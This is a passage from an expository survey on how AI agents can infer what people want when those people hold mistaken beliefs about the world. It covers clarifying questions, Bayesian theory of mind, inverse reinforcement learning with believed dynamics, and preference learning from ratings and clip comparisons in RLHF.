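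Suppose the only road on the tourist's map crosses a bridge and then runs through a market square and a park. The bridge is actually closed, and the metro can take the tourist through the square or the park but not both, so the largest achievable combinations are the square alone and the park alone. The robot has to choose which questions to ask, and it treats yes and no as equally likely answers to each.

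If the robot asks about the bridge first and the answer is yes, it can stop asking, because it cannot satisfy the tourist. If the answer is no, it asks about the square. If the tourist doesn't need the square, the robot can go through the park without asking whether the tourist cares about the park. If the tourist does need the square, the robot must also ask about the park. This order takes 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 if the robot starts with the square and 3 if it asks about everything.

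Asking about the unreachable places first works best because the robot cannot settle on a route until it knows that the tourist doesn't need the bridge. It can delay that question but can skip it only if it finds another reason to give up. To find the best order for the remaining questions, the robot treats the questioning as a Markov decision process, in which each state records the answers so far and each action is a question. If two strategies tie for the fewest questions, it prefers the one that leads to shorter routes.

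In simulations by Tulli and colleagues, the method did not reduce the number of questions in one of the four kinds of world on the largest grids. The search also became much slower, taking more than five minutes to narrow down the candidates on a grid of only 64 cells. They suggest approximate methods, and using language models to supply knowledge about what users know and want.

The definition of a bottleneck is also narrow. If the tourist's map showed two bridges, neither would be a bottleneck, although crossing the river would still be unavoidable. The robot would have no reason to ask about either bridge, and could take the tourist under the river even if the tourist wanted to see it. The method also treats every requirement as absolute. If a tourist says the bridge is essential but it turns out to be closed, the tourist may still want to see the museum, but the robot would report that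 it has no plan.

### What a question has to mention

Both methods depend on asking about particular facts or places. A general question like "Is that all you want?" fails because the user checks the request against the outcomes they can imagine. Those outcomes all include the water or the river, so the user honestly answers yes.

The question "Would you mind if the tea had no water in it?" is different because it describes a possibility missing from the user's model. The user only has to recognise that they don't want it. Tulli and colleagues rely on this difference between recognising a requirement and listing every requirement in advance, and note that methods for learning from people's preferences rely on it too.

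Even so, users answer based on what they believe. If the robot asks "Do you need me to use the ladder?", a user who thinks the ladder is the only way to the good leaves may well say yes. The robot would then wrongly conclude that it cannot do the job. It would do better to say that it can reach the leaves without the ladder and then ask whether the user still wants it to climb. This adds some model reconciliation to the question. The problem could not arise in the experiments because the programs that answered the questions had access to the true goal.

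The robot also has to work out which question to ask. The user's plan or map narrows the choice in the tea and museum examples, but chatbot users often provide neither. Sikes and Sreedharan describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. A language model may be able to anticipate this from general knowledge of how people pay their rent. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests for this kind of knowledge, for example with a user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts.

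Current agents seldom ask about requirements the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. On tasks that involve finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

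The answers could also make the agent do worse. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024. The agent failed all four times, although it succeeded when it carried out the original request without asking.

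## Reading goals from the actions of mistaken people

An agent that can't ask people what they want can try to infer it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, but it normally assumes the person knows how the environment works. On that assumption, a student who walks across campus to a locked library must have wanted to visit a locked library. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give this example and list some better explanations. The student may think the library is open on Sundays. He may be almost sure it is closed but need a book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the drop box.

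Bayesian inverse planning compares such explanations using the same calculation as in the two-switch example, but the evidence is a series of actions, and the person may learn something while acting.

### A truck that never came

Baker and his co-authors tested the idea with short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From the office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

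Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation. An agent using true-world inference would assume that the student knew where every truck was. It would therefore treat the walk around the building as random error and conclude that the student likes Korean food best. On a day when all the trucks were available, it would order the student Korean food instead of Mexican.

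The walk alone does not show how much the student prefers Mexican food. Suppose each step costs one point and the far spot is ten steps beyond the Korean truck. If the Mexican truck is there, the student pays for ten extra steps. If not, the student pays for twenty and eats Korean food after all. With p as the student's probability that the Mexican truck is there, and M and K as the values of the two meals, the walk is worthwhile when

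p(M − 10) + (1 − p)(K − 20) > K, which simplifies to M − K > 20/p − 10

A student who is 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck needs to prefer it by only about 12 points to go looking for it, while one who thinks the chance is only 20% must prefer it by 90. A confident false belief with a weak preference therefore produces the same path as a doubtful belief with a strong preference. An observer needs other evidence to tell which combination led to the path, such as how often the Mexican truck usually comes.

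The full model represents the student's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP in which the person cannot see the whole state and plans from beliefs about it. Students update these beliefs when they see a parking spot. In the 2011 study, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of desires and 0.76 with their ratings of beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student knew where everything was.

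In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with 73 scenarios and more competing models.

| Model | Correlation with people on desires | Correlation with people on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
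| Cues from movement only, no beliefs or desires | 0.62 | 0.77 |

True-world inference still does fairly well on desires because people usually walk towards what they want. The bottom row is a bigger problem for the full model, because a formula that used only the direction of movement predicted people's judgements of belief just as well, once the researchers had fitted ten weights to the answers. The formula did much worse in a second experiment, even with 48 weights.

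In that experiment, people knew the student's preferences but could not see the food carts, and had to work out where they were from the student's path. In one case, the student prefers Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghani and Burmese carts may be closed. The student sees the cart in the north, goes to look in the west, and comes back to eat in the north. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghani cart was in the west but closed. Their answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the full model's and 0.61 with answers based on movement alone. A helpful agent might need this kind of inference too, because when a person does something odd, the agent may be the one who is wrong about the world.

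These correlations show that the model reasons much as people do, but they cannot show that its answers are right, because the students were animated shapes with no real preferences.

### The farther doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes walkers who may lack willpower as well as information. They move around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. One walker ignores the nearer doughnut shop and eats at the farther one.

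If the farther shop is only a few steps away, a slight preference for its doughnuts would explain the choice. But a walker with no preference would make the same choice after wrongly concluding that the nearer shop was closed. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because only the second walker would want to know that the nearer shop is open. A third possibility is that the walker set out for the café, passed the farther doughnut shop on the way and gave in to temptation.

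When Evans and his co-authors asked 31 people to explain this path in their own words, they gave all three explanations. One person wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location". Another 40 people explained the path of a walker who takes a roundabout route to the café, past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or may have been avoiding the doughnuts.

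The model searches for combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses that would make each path likely. The path suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence for or against that liking if the walker knew the shop was closed. An agent that later learned what the walker had believed could therefore revise its estimate of the walker's preferences.

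For both paths, the model and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation. They rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which can explain these paths only if the values of the meals fall within a narrow range.

In a final test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker really preferred the café, and 54% of people's answers agreed. This agreement was less informative than before because the margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a better standard than human opinion for judging such methods.

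### Pilots who expect a slower game

The students and walkers were wrong about where a truck was or whether a shop was open, but people can also be wrong about the dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies this with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners crash a lot. The researchers suggest that their choices would be sensible in a slower game, where the forces are weaker and the craft takes longer to fall.

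To find out what game a pilot has in mind, it is no use recording what happens after each button press, because that reveals only the real dynamics. The evidence is which button the pilot chose. The method works backwards from that choice with three equations:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

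In the first equation, the pilot is more likely to choose action a in state s the higher its value Q(s, a). The second, the soft Bellman equation, defines that value as the immediate reward the pilot expects plus the discounted value of the state the pilot expects to reach. T is the dynamics as the pilot believes them to be. The third defines the value of a state, V, by combining the values of all the actions available there, with the best ones counting most. The Bellman equation is called "soft" because an ordinary one would use only the best action.

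Suppose an agent knows that the person at the two switches values the safe state at 2 points and the unsafe state at 0. If the person has the wiring right, the equations give a probability of 0.12 that they press the left switch, which leads to danger. If they have it backwards, the probability is 0.88. Each left press therefore multiplies the odds that they have it backwards by about 7.4. An agent that starts by assigning this mistake a 10% probability would assign it about 98% after three left presses, provided the person never sees where the presses lead. If the agent instead thought the person equally likely to want either state, it would learn nothing about their view of the wiring from the same presses.

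This is why Reddy and his co-authors begin with tasks whose rewards are known. Their algorithm searches for values Qᵢ for each task i, and a single set of believed dynamics T for all of them, that minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum is over the person's recorded choices and is small when the model gives those choices high probability. In the second sum, δ is the error in the soft Bellman equation for the given values, and the constant ρ sets how heavily that error counts. Once the algorithm has learned the dynamics the person believes in, an agent can use those dynamics to infer what the person wants on a new task.

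### Ruling out convenient beliefs

Many sets of beliefs can explain the same actions, even when the goal is known. For example, if a person always heads for one target, the algorithm could infer that they expect every button to lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues use two regularisers to steer the algorithm away from such answers.

The simplest way to separate a person's goals from their mistaken beliefs is to watch them do several tasks. The same button cannot lead straight to two different targets from the same place, so a second target rules out the belief that the button leads straight to the first.

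The other is a prior that ties the person's beliefs to the real dynamics:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a means to do what action b really does. Someone might think that the left button moves them down, but only if some button really does. They cannot expect it to take them across the map in one jump. This restriction makes the search much smaller, but it excludes any belief in an outcome that is impossible in the real world.

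### From an intended state to a real action

Once the agent has a model of the pilot's beliefs, it can help without knowing where the pilot wants to land. At each moment, it takes the button the pilot presses and uses the believed dynamics to predict the state the pilot expects next. It then carries out whichever real action comes closest to producing that state:

chosen action = the a that minimises D_KL(T(s′ | s, a_pilot) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

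The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the pilot tries to fire a thruster expecting a gentle nudge, but firing it would tip the craft over, the agent can pick a different action whose effect is closer to a nudge.

The intended goal here is only the next state. That makes the inference easy to act on dozens of times a minute, but it also means the agent follows the pilot's plan one step at a time without checking whether the whole plan is good. This would not matter at the two switches, because the task there is a single step.

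### What the simulations found

The first tests used simulated users whose beliefs the researchers had set. In a grid of 49 cells, one user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently in different places. The algorithm learned the first user's beliefs more easily. It became more accurate as it saw more tasks. The prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere but had mixed effects otherwise.

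Another simulated user had to steer an object to a target without understanding inertia. The arrow keys changed the object's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its velocity and that it would stop when the key was released. Without help, the user kept overshooting the target or left the area. Using data from 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly inferred both mistaken beliefs, and with the agent's help the user tended to go straight to the target.

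A further experiment tested goal inference directly. The researchers ran IRL on the behaviour of the user whose buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere, trained an agent on the inferred reward, and scored the agent by the user's real reward. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to learn the reward. The same method recovered an accurate reward when it used the dynamics the user believed in, which had been learned beforehand.

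A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), objected that this comparison was unfair and that reward and dynamics should be learned together. The published paper tests joint learning with a variant of an earlier method by Herman and colleagues, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result gives a reason to expect trouble with joint learning, and the two-stage method avoids some of it by using tasks where the goal is already known.

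The same approach might work for written rewards. An agent could ask a designer to write rewards for a few practice tasks with agreed goals, infer the designer's model of the world from those rewards, and then use that model to interpret the reward for the real task. The designer's beliefs would have to stay the same throughout, as Reddy and his co-authors assume for their pilots, so the designer should not see the results of the practice rewards until all the rewards are written.

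### Twelve players

In the test with people, 12 players each practiced briefly, then played 45 games with assistance and 45 without. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. The researchers described the game's physics with seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, and tried 100 random settings to see which best explained the players' choices. Game speed mattered far more than the other numbers, and the best fit was a game slower than the real one.

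With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. The paper plots each player's success and crash rates without giving the numbers, but it reports that both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them keep it steady.

Players' agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. Players thus seem to have distinguished between the buttons they pressed and the actions they intended.

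Practice could have produced the same improvement if everyone had played without assistance first, so the researchers varied the order. Players who began with assistance had no earlier unassisted games to fit a model to, so the researchers used a model fitted to the unassisted games of all previous players. They later checked that each player's own games led to the same model. The order of play therefore does not explain the result. But players reported improving more during the assisted games (5.83 against 3.08), so some of the benefit may have come from controls that were easier to learn.

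It is less certain that the players held a false belief. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls, but reacts too slowly, might also play as though the game were slower. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this possibility about the grid experiments. It hardly applies there, because the users were simulated, but it is a fair question about the human players. Reddy and his colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much to think through.

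Whether a player misunderstands the physics or reacts slowly may not matter for steering, since the same correction helps in either case. It would matter for an agent that tried to help by explaining the physics, which would do little for a player with slow reactions. Asking players to predict where the craft will be a second later, with plenty of time to answer, would help separate the two explanations. Another useful comparison would be a game that ran more slowly, with no model of the player.

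The study also did not test whether an agent can learn a person's unknown goal. Every player was trying to land between the flags, and nobody used the players' games to infer a reward. A second reviewer suggested giving players a different goal, such as hovering, which would have allowed such a test. The paper's evidence on inferring goals from mistaken people's behaviour therefore comes from the simulated grid.

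### Foraging animals and larger sets of beliefs

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they study animals, which cannot say what they expect or how much they dislike effort. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes a method for inferring both from behaviour, so that researchers can look for the animal's beliefs in its brain activity. The paper's example is an animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears. A coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food, and opening a box or walking to the other one takes effort.

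An animal that often opens a box may expect food to return quickly, or it may not mind pressing the button. To separate these explanations, the method alternates between estimating what the animal believed at each moment, given a guess about its assumptions and how much it dislikes each action, and adjusting that guess to make the animal's actions more likely.

The researchers tried this on a simulated animal that thought food came and went faster than it did. At one box, food had a 15% chance of appearing at each step, but the animal assumed 20%. The method recovered the animal's mistaken assumptions and its costs. This is a better result for learning beliefs and rewards together than the one on Reddy's grid, but the conditions were favourable because the animal understood how the task worked, was wrong only about a few numbers, and chose its actions exactly as the method assumed. NeurIPS's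 reviews of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) describe an extension to tasks where quantities such as position vary smoothly. The extension also recovered the beliefs and rewards of simulated agents, but it was not compared with a rival method.

A designer can be wrong about far more than a few numbers. Reddy and his colleagues used at most seven numbers to describe the believed dynamics in their tasks with continuous motion, and say that larger models would need better regularisers. More complicated beliefs can be described in sentences. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) infer a person's goals, beliefs and plans together from their actions, then use the result to judge statements about what the person believes.

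*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) develops this into a model that translates ordinary sentences into a formal language, then checks them against the inferred beliefs. In its experiment, people watched a character search a maze for keys hidden in boxes and rated statements about what the character thought. These beliefs are still about where things are, not how they work. But designers also state their beliefs in documentation and code comments, and an agent could check those statements against the rewards they write.

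## Ratings and choices from people who misunderstand the robot

A robot can show people what it does and ask for their opinion, instead of watching what they do. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It sensibly cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. Its owner gives it a low rating because they don't know about the problem. If the robot assumes that the owner understands its limits, it may conclude that they would rather it get stuck in the living room than skip it.

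### Marking the robot against an expectation

Gong and Zhang assume that a rater first works out how the robot ought to behave, given what the rater wants and how the rater believes the robot works. The rater then marks the robot by how well it matches. If the robot takes actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, the predicted rating is:

rating = top mark × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the rater expects, in which better actions have higher probabilities. The nth root turns the product into a geometric mean, so a long demonstration doesn't score lower merely for having more steps.

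The expected policy depends on the reward, a weighted sum of state features, and on the rater's beliefs about the dynamics. These beliefs are a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, infers the reward and the beliefs together. It starts with a Gaussian prior over the weights and, for each next-state distribution, a Dirichlet prior, which is a standard choice for probabilities.

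The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate, because every combination of weights and beliefs poses a new planning problem. GeReL therefore uses variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to bring it as close as possible to the real one. It does this by maximising

E_q[log p(ratings, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

where w stands for the weights and Θ for the believed dynamics. The first term rewards explanations that fit the ratings and the priors, and the second stops q from settling on a single explanation too soon. In each round, the algorithm draws samples from q, plans for each one to find the behaviour that such a rater would expect, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts q towards the samples that did best.

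Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with simulated raters, using a 49-cell grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One rater had the up and down actions the wrong way round, and another was wrong about all four directions. The table shows how far each method's inferred reward was from the real one.

| Method | Rater's beliefs | Error, two directions wrong | Error, four directions wrong |
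|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Inferred | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Variant of Herman and colleagues' method | Inferred | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL without belief inference | Assumed correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Assumed correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

GeReL had roughly half the error of the two methods that assumed the rater was right. Those two methods learned a reward that pointed in the opposite direction.

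But a rating can be as ambiguous as the designer's reward for the left switch. If the robot presses the right switch and ends up safe, the formula predicts the same low rating from a rater who has the wiring backwards as from one who wants the unsafe state, because both expected the robot to press the left switch. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes this ambiguity worse, and they rely on the priors to choose between the explanations.

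The formula also leaves out the outcome, though a rater who watched the robot arrive safely would probably be pleased, no matter how surprising the route was.

### Coffee in the rain

In a study with people, Gong and Zhang used a robot that fetches coffee from a café. When it rains, the robot can either get wet or use an umbrella, which may make it spill the coffee. Two groups of participants saw the same seven demonstrations, one with a humanoid robot and the other with a mobile robot. The researchers had set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people for each group and kept 12 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

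Before seeing any demonstrations, the participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the humanoid as more likely than the mobile robot to spill coffee while using an umbrella (averages of 3.58 and 2.92, p = 0.047), although the mobile robot was actually more likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (averages of 3.67 and 2.83, p = 0.027).

GeReL correctly inferred the direction of both differences from the ratings alone. The version that assumed people had correct beliefs inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

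This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The task is described by six yes-or-no features, which allow up to 64 states, and seven ratings per person are too few to reveal what someone believes about each state. The results must therefore have depended heavily on the priors. The participants were also wrong only relative to spill rates that the researchers chose and nobody could have guessed from a picture.

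### An elf near a cliff

The robot's appearance affected both what Gong and Zhang's participants wanted and what they believed, so the study can't show that beliefs alone change feedback. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether they do, with 211 people, mostly undergraduates.

Participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who must cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. They were randomly shown maps with either grass or ice, then read one of two descriptions of the ground. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and explained that cliff edges were completely safe. The other warned that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal was the same for everyone. Elfie never carried out a plan, so participants could not learn from the result.

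After reading the description, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles to stop Elfie and make her replan. The researchers scored each answer by how closely the resulting route resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for firm ground.

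They used mediation analysis to test whether beliefs accounted for the change in feedback. This method splits the effect of the description into a part that runs through perceived risk and a part that does not. The estimates below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe description on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived risk on cautious feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
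| Safe description on feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Safe description on feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

People who read that the ground was safe thought slipping was less likely and steered Elfie closer to the holes. The researchers found no significant difference between the three games. They conclude that an agent can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of choices.

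Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the rest may come from the wording, since "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" could change how much people mind a fall, which is part of the reward, as well as how likely they think a fall is. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random but could not assign perceived risk itself, so these shares are less certain than the total effect.

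Shaheen and his co-authors give an example of how a standard learner could misread such feedback. If users avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the agent may learn that they like long walks. This could easily happen on the study's maps, where each step lost 1 point, a fall lost 100, and a tile beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it if the ground was slippery. Someone who believes the ground is slippery would accept six extra steps to avoid an expected loss of about 33 points. A learner that assumes the person knows the ground is firm would have to attribute those extra steps to a taste for walking or a dislike of edges. The study did not fit a reward to the participants' feedback, so it doesn't show how large the error would be in practice.

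### A corridor that seems to wrap around

GeReL deals with a false belief by estimating it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, look for a way to learn the reward without finding out what the person believes. They work with choices between two clips, each a short stretch of behaviour that stops before the task is over. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The learner gives each clip a score that depends on the unknown reward, and assumes that people usually choose the clip with the higher score:

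P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. Suppose the robot is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, with the treasure in cell 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step it spends in any other cell and loses none for staying with the treasure. It starts in cell 2. Clip A shows it taking one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4.

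The left end is a dead end. But someone who thinks that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will believe that cell 1 is one step from the treasure. Here are three ways to score the clips, for a person who holds this belief and for one who doesn't:

| Score | Formula | Wraps: A | Wraps: B | Dead end: A | Dead end: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
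| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(last state) | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 |

Partial return, the usual choice, adds up the rewards within the clip. It favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter, but someone who knows about the dead end would surely choose B.

Cumulative advantage measures how far each action falls short of the best one. V(s) is the reward still to come from state s if the robot acts optimally, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity if it takes action a first. A score of 0 means every action in the clip was the best available.

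Bootstrapped return adds the rewards in the clip to the value the person expects after the clip ends. In the corridor, this sum is the negative of the total number of steps the person thinks the robot will need. A person who thinks the corridor wraps around expects two steps after choosing A and five after choosing B.

For these two clips, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices, but a learner infers different things from those choices under each. In both rows, A leads by 3 points if the person thinks the corridor wraps around and trails by 2 if not.

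Suppose the person thinks the corridor wraps around and so chooses A 95% of the time. A learner that uses cumulative advantage infers that moving left was the right thing to do. It applies true-world inference to the choices, interpreting them as if the person knew that the left end is a dead end, and so infers that the person wants the robot there. The robot then goes to the left end and keeps pushing against the wall.

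A learner that uses partial return makes a different mistake. It infers that the rewards in A exceed those in B by 3 points, when they really differ by 1, so it attributes the extra 2 points to what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if both clips always start in the same state and last one step, the learned reward equals the person's estimate of value plus a constant. In the corridor, cell 1 would then get as much reward as cell 6, which is right beside the treasure.

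The same mistake can occur even when nobody has a false belief. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent trained on people's choices to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People preferred clips in which the agent got closer to the key, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder.

A learner that uses bootstrapped return treats reward and value as separate unknowns. It can separate them by comparing clips that end in the same cell. Suppose one clip goes straight from cell 2 to cell 3, and another goes from 2 to 1, back to 2 and then to 3. Both end in cell 3, so the value there cancels out. The first clip is two steps shorter and leads by 2 points whatever the person believes about the corridor, so each step subtracts 1 point. The learner can then return to A and B. A is one step shorter, which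 accounts for 1 point of its 3-point lead. The other 2 must come from the person's belief that cell 1 is closer to the treasure than cell 4.

The learner now drops the estimated values, plans with the rewards and the true map, and sends the robot right.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms about lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete futures that never end.

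- **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks lotteries as the person does, by the total reward expected in the long run.
- **Alignment.** There is a single imagined future, consisting of a policy and a set of dynamics, that the person applies to every clip. The person prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer A followed by that future to B followed by the same future.

By the theorem, some pair of a reward r and a value function V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips through bootstrapped return, and in any such pair, r also gives the person's ranking of lotteries. This holds even if the imagined dynamics are completely wrong and the imagined policy is not a good one.

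False beliefs end up in V because they affect only what the person imagines happening after the clip. The person can see which states the robot passed through, so they can judge those steps without a theory of the dynamics. The imagined future depends only on the clip's last state, so the beliefs contribute one number for each possible last state, and V can take any value there. The imagined future also shifts the whole reward by a constant, but this doesn't change how the reward ranks futures that never end.

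To prove the second part, Marklund and Van Roy compare long clips with the same last state, so that V cancels out. Suppose a step's reward is 60% of the way from the lowest possible reward to the highest. A person should be indifferent between many repetitions of that step and a sequence with 60% best steps and 40% worst ones. Enough such comparisons determine every reward, apart from the scale and the constant.

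They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One thought the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The learner recovered the same reward from either person's choices, but it took about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 600 choices per cell, far more than anyone would be willing to make. Learning was slower when the researchers made the values two, four or eight times larger, because expectations then outweighed the rewards. It was faster when they used clips that ended in the same state.

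### When beliefs don't stay in the value term

The second axiom requires that a person's beliefs stay the same from clip to clip. In the simulations, the robot sometimes bumped into a wall and stayed where it was, but the person who believed it could pass through walls never learned from this. A real person probably would. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

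Seeing the robot perform well or badly may also change what people expect from it next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. The participants then chose between clips of fast and cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The clips people compare might change their expectations in the same way.

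The theorem also requires an imagined future in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. This excludes people who believe some mistakes are permanent. The designer at the two switches is one of them, because the robot can never leave either the safe or the unsafe end state.

Real clips may not contain the comparisons that the proof requires, either. Suppose the task ends as soon as the robot collects the treasure. Every clip that includes the treasure then stops at the same final point, and no other clip does. The learner could subtract 100 from the treasure's reward and from the value of every cell, and every comparison would stay the same, so it could not determine whether the treasure was worth collecting. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the person has preferences between all sequences of states and actions, including ones the robot could never carry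 out.

Inference is also harder when people judge a plan instead of something that has happened. In Shaheen and colleagues' choice game, both routes led to the cookie, so any value after the end would cancel out. Participants' beliefs still affected their choices, because they were thinking about where Elfie might slip along the way. A learner that treated the two plans as finished walks would infer that people dislike edges, even if it used bootstrapped return. Dandekar and colleagues told people that their choices would help improve the car, which invited them to think about what could go wrong if the car tried the same thing again.

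So it matters what people think they are judging. If they see where the robot ended up and judge only that, much of the problem disappears. In the two-switch example, a person who sees that one press leads to safety and the other to danger can choose correctly without knowing anything about the wiring. This assumes the clip shows what really happened, which the next section discusses.

### What people seem to score

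No experiment has yet established that people choose by bootstrapped return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had been taught the rules of a delivery game. Regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed, predicted the choices with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. People were therefore considering more than the rewards in the clip. But because they had been taught the rules and nothing in the game happened by chance, the study doesn't show how people with false beliefs choose.

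The answer matters because a learner based on bootstrapped return can infer the wrong reward from some people. Marklund and Van Roy show that it still recovers the right reward from people who look only at partial return, because it can set all the values to zero. But it can fail with people who choose by cumulative advantage and have the dynamics wrong, because their false beliefs affect how they judge each step. Learners based on the other two scores can fail with these people too. Someone who wrongly thinks the corridor wraps around might approve of a robot pushing against the left wall because they think it was the right thing to try, even though the clip shows the robot getting nowhere.

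Another approach is to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to follow a particular score brought their choices closer to it. Rewording the question also helped in some cases. But in a follow-up, people trained on one task did not follow one of the scores on a new task, perhaps because the training was tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return to future work.

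### Estimating a belief or setting it aside

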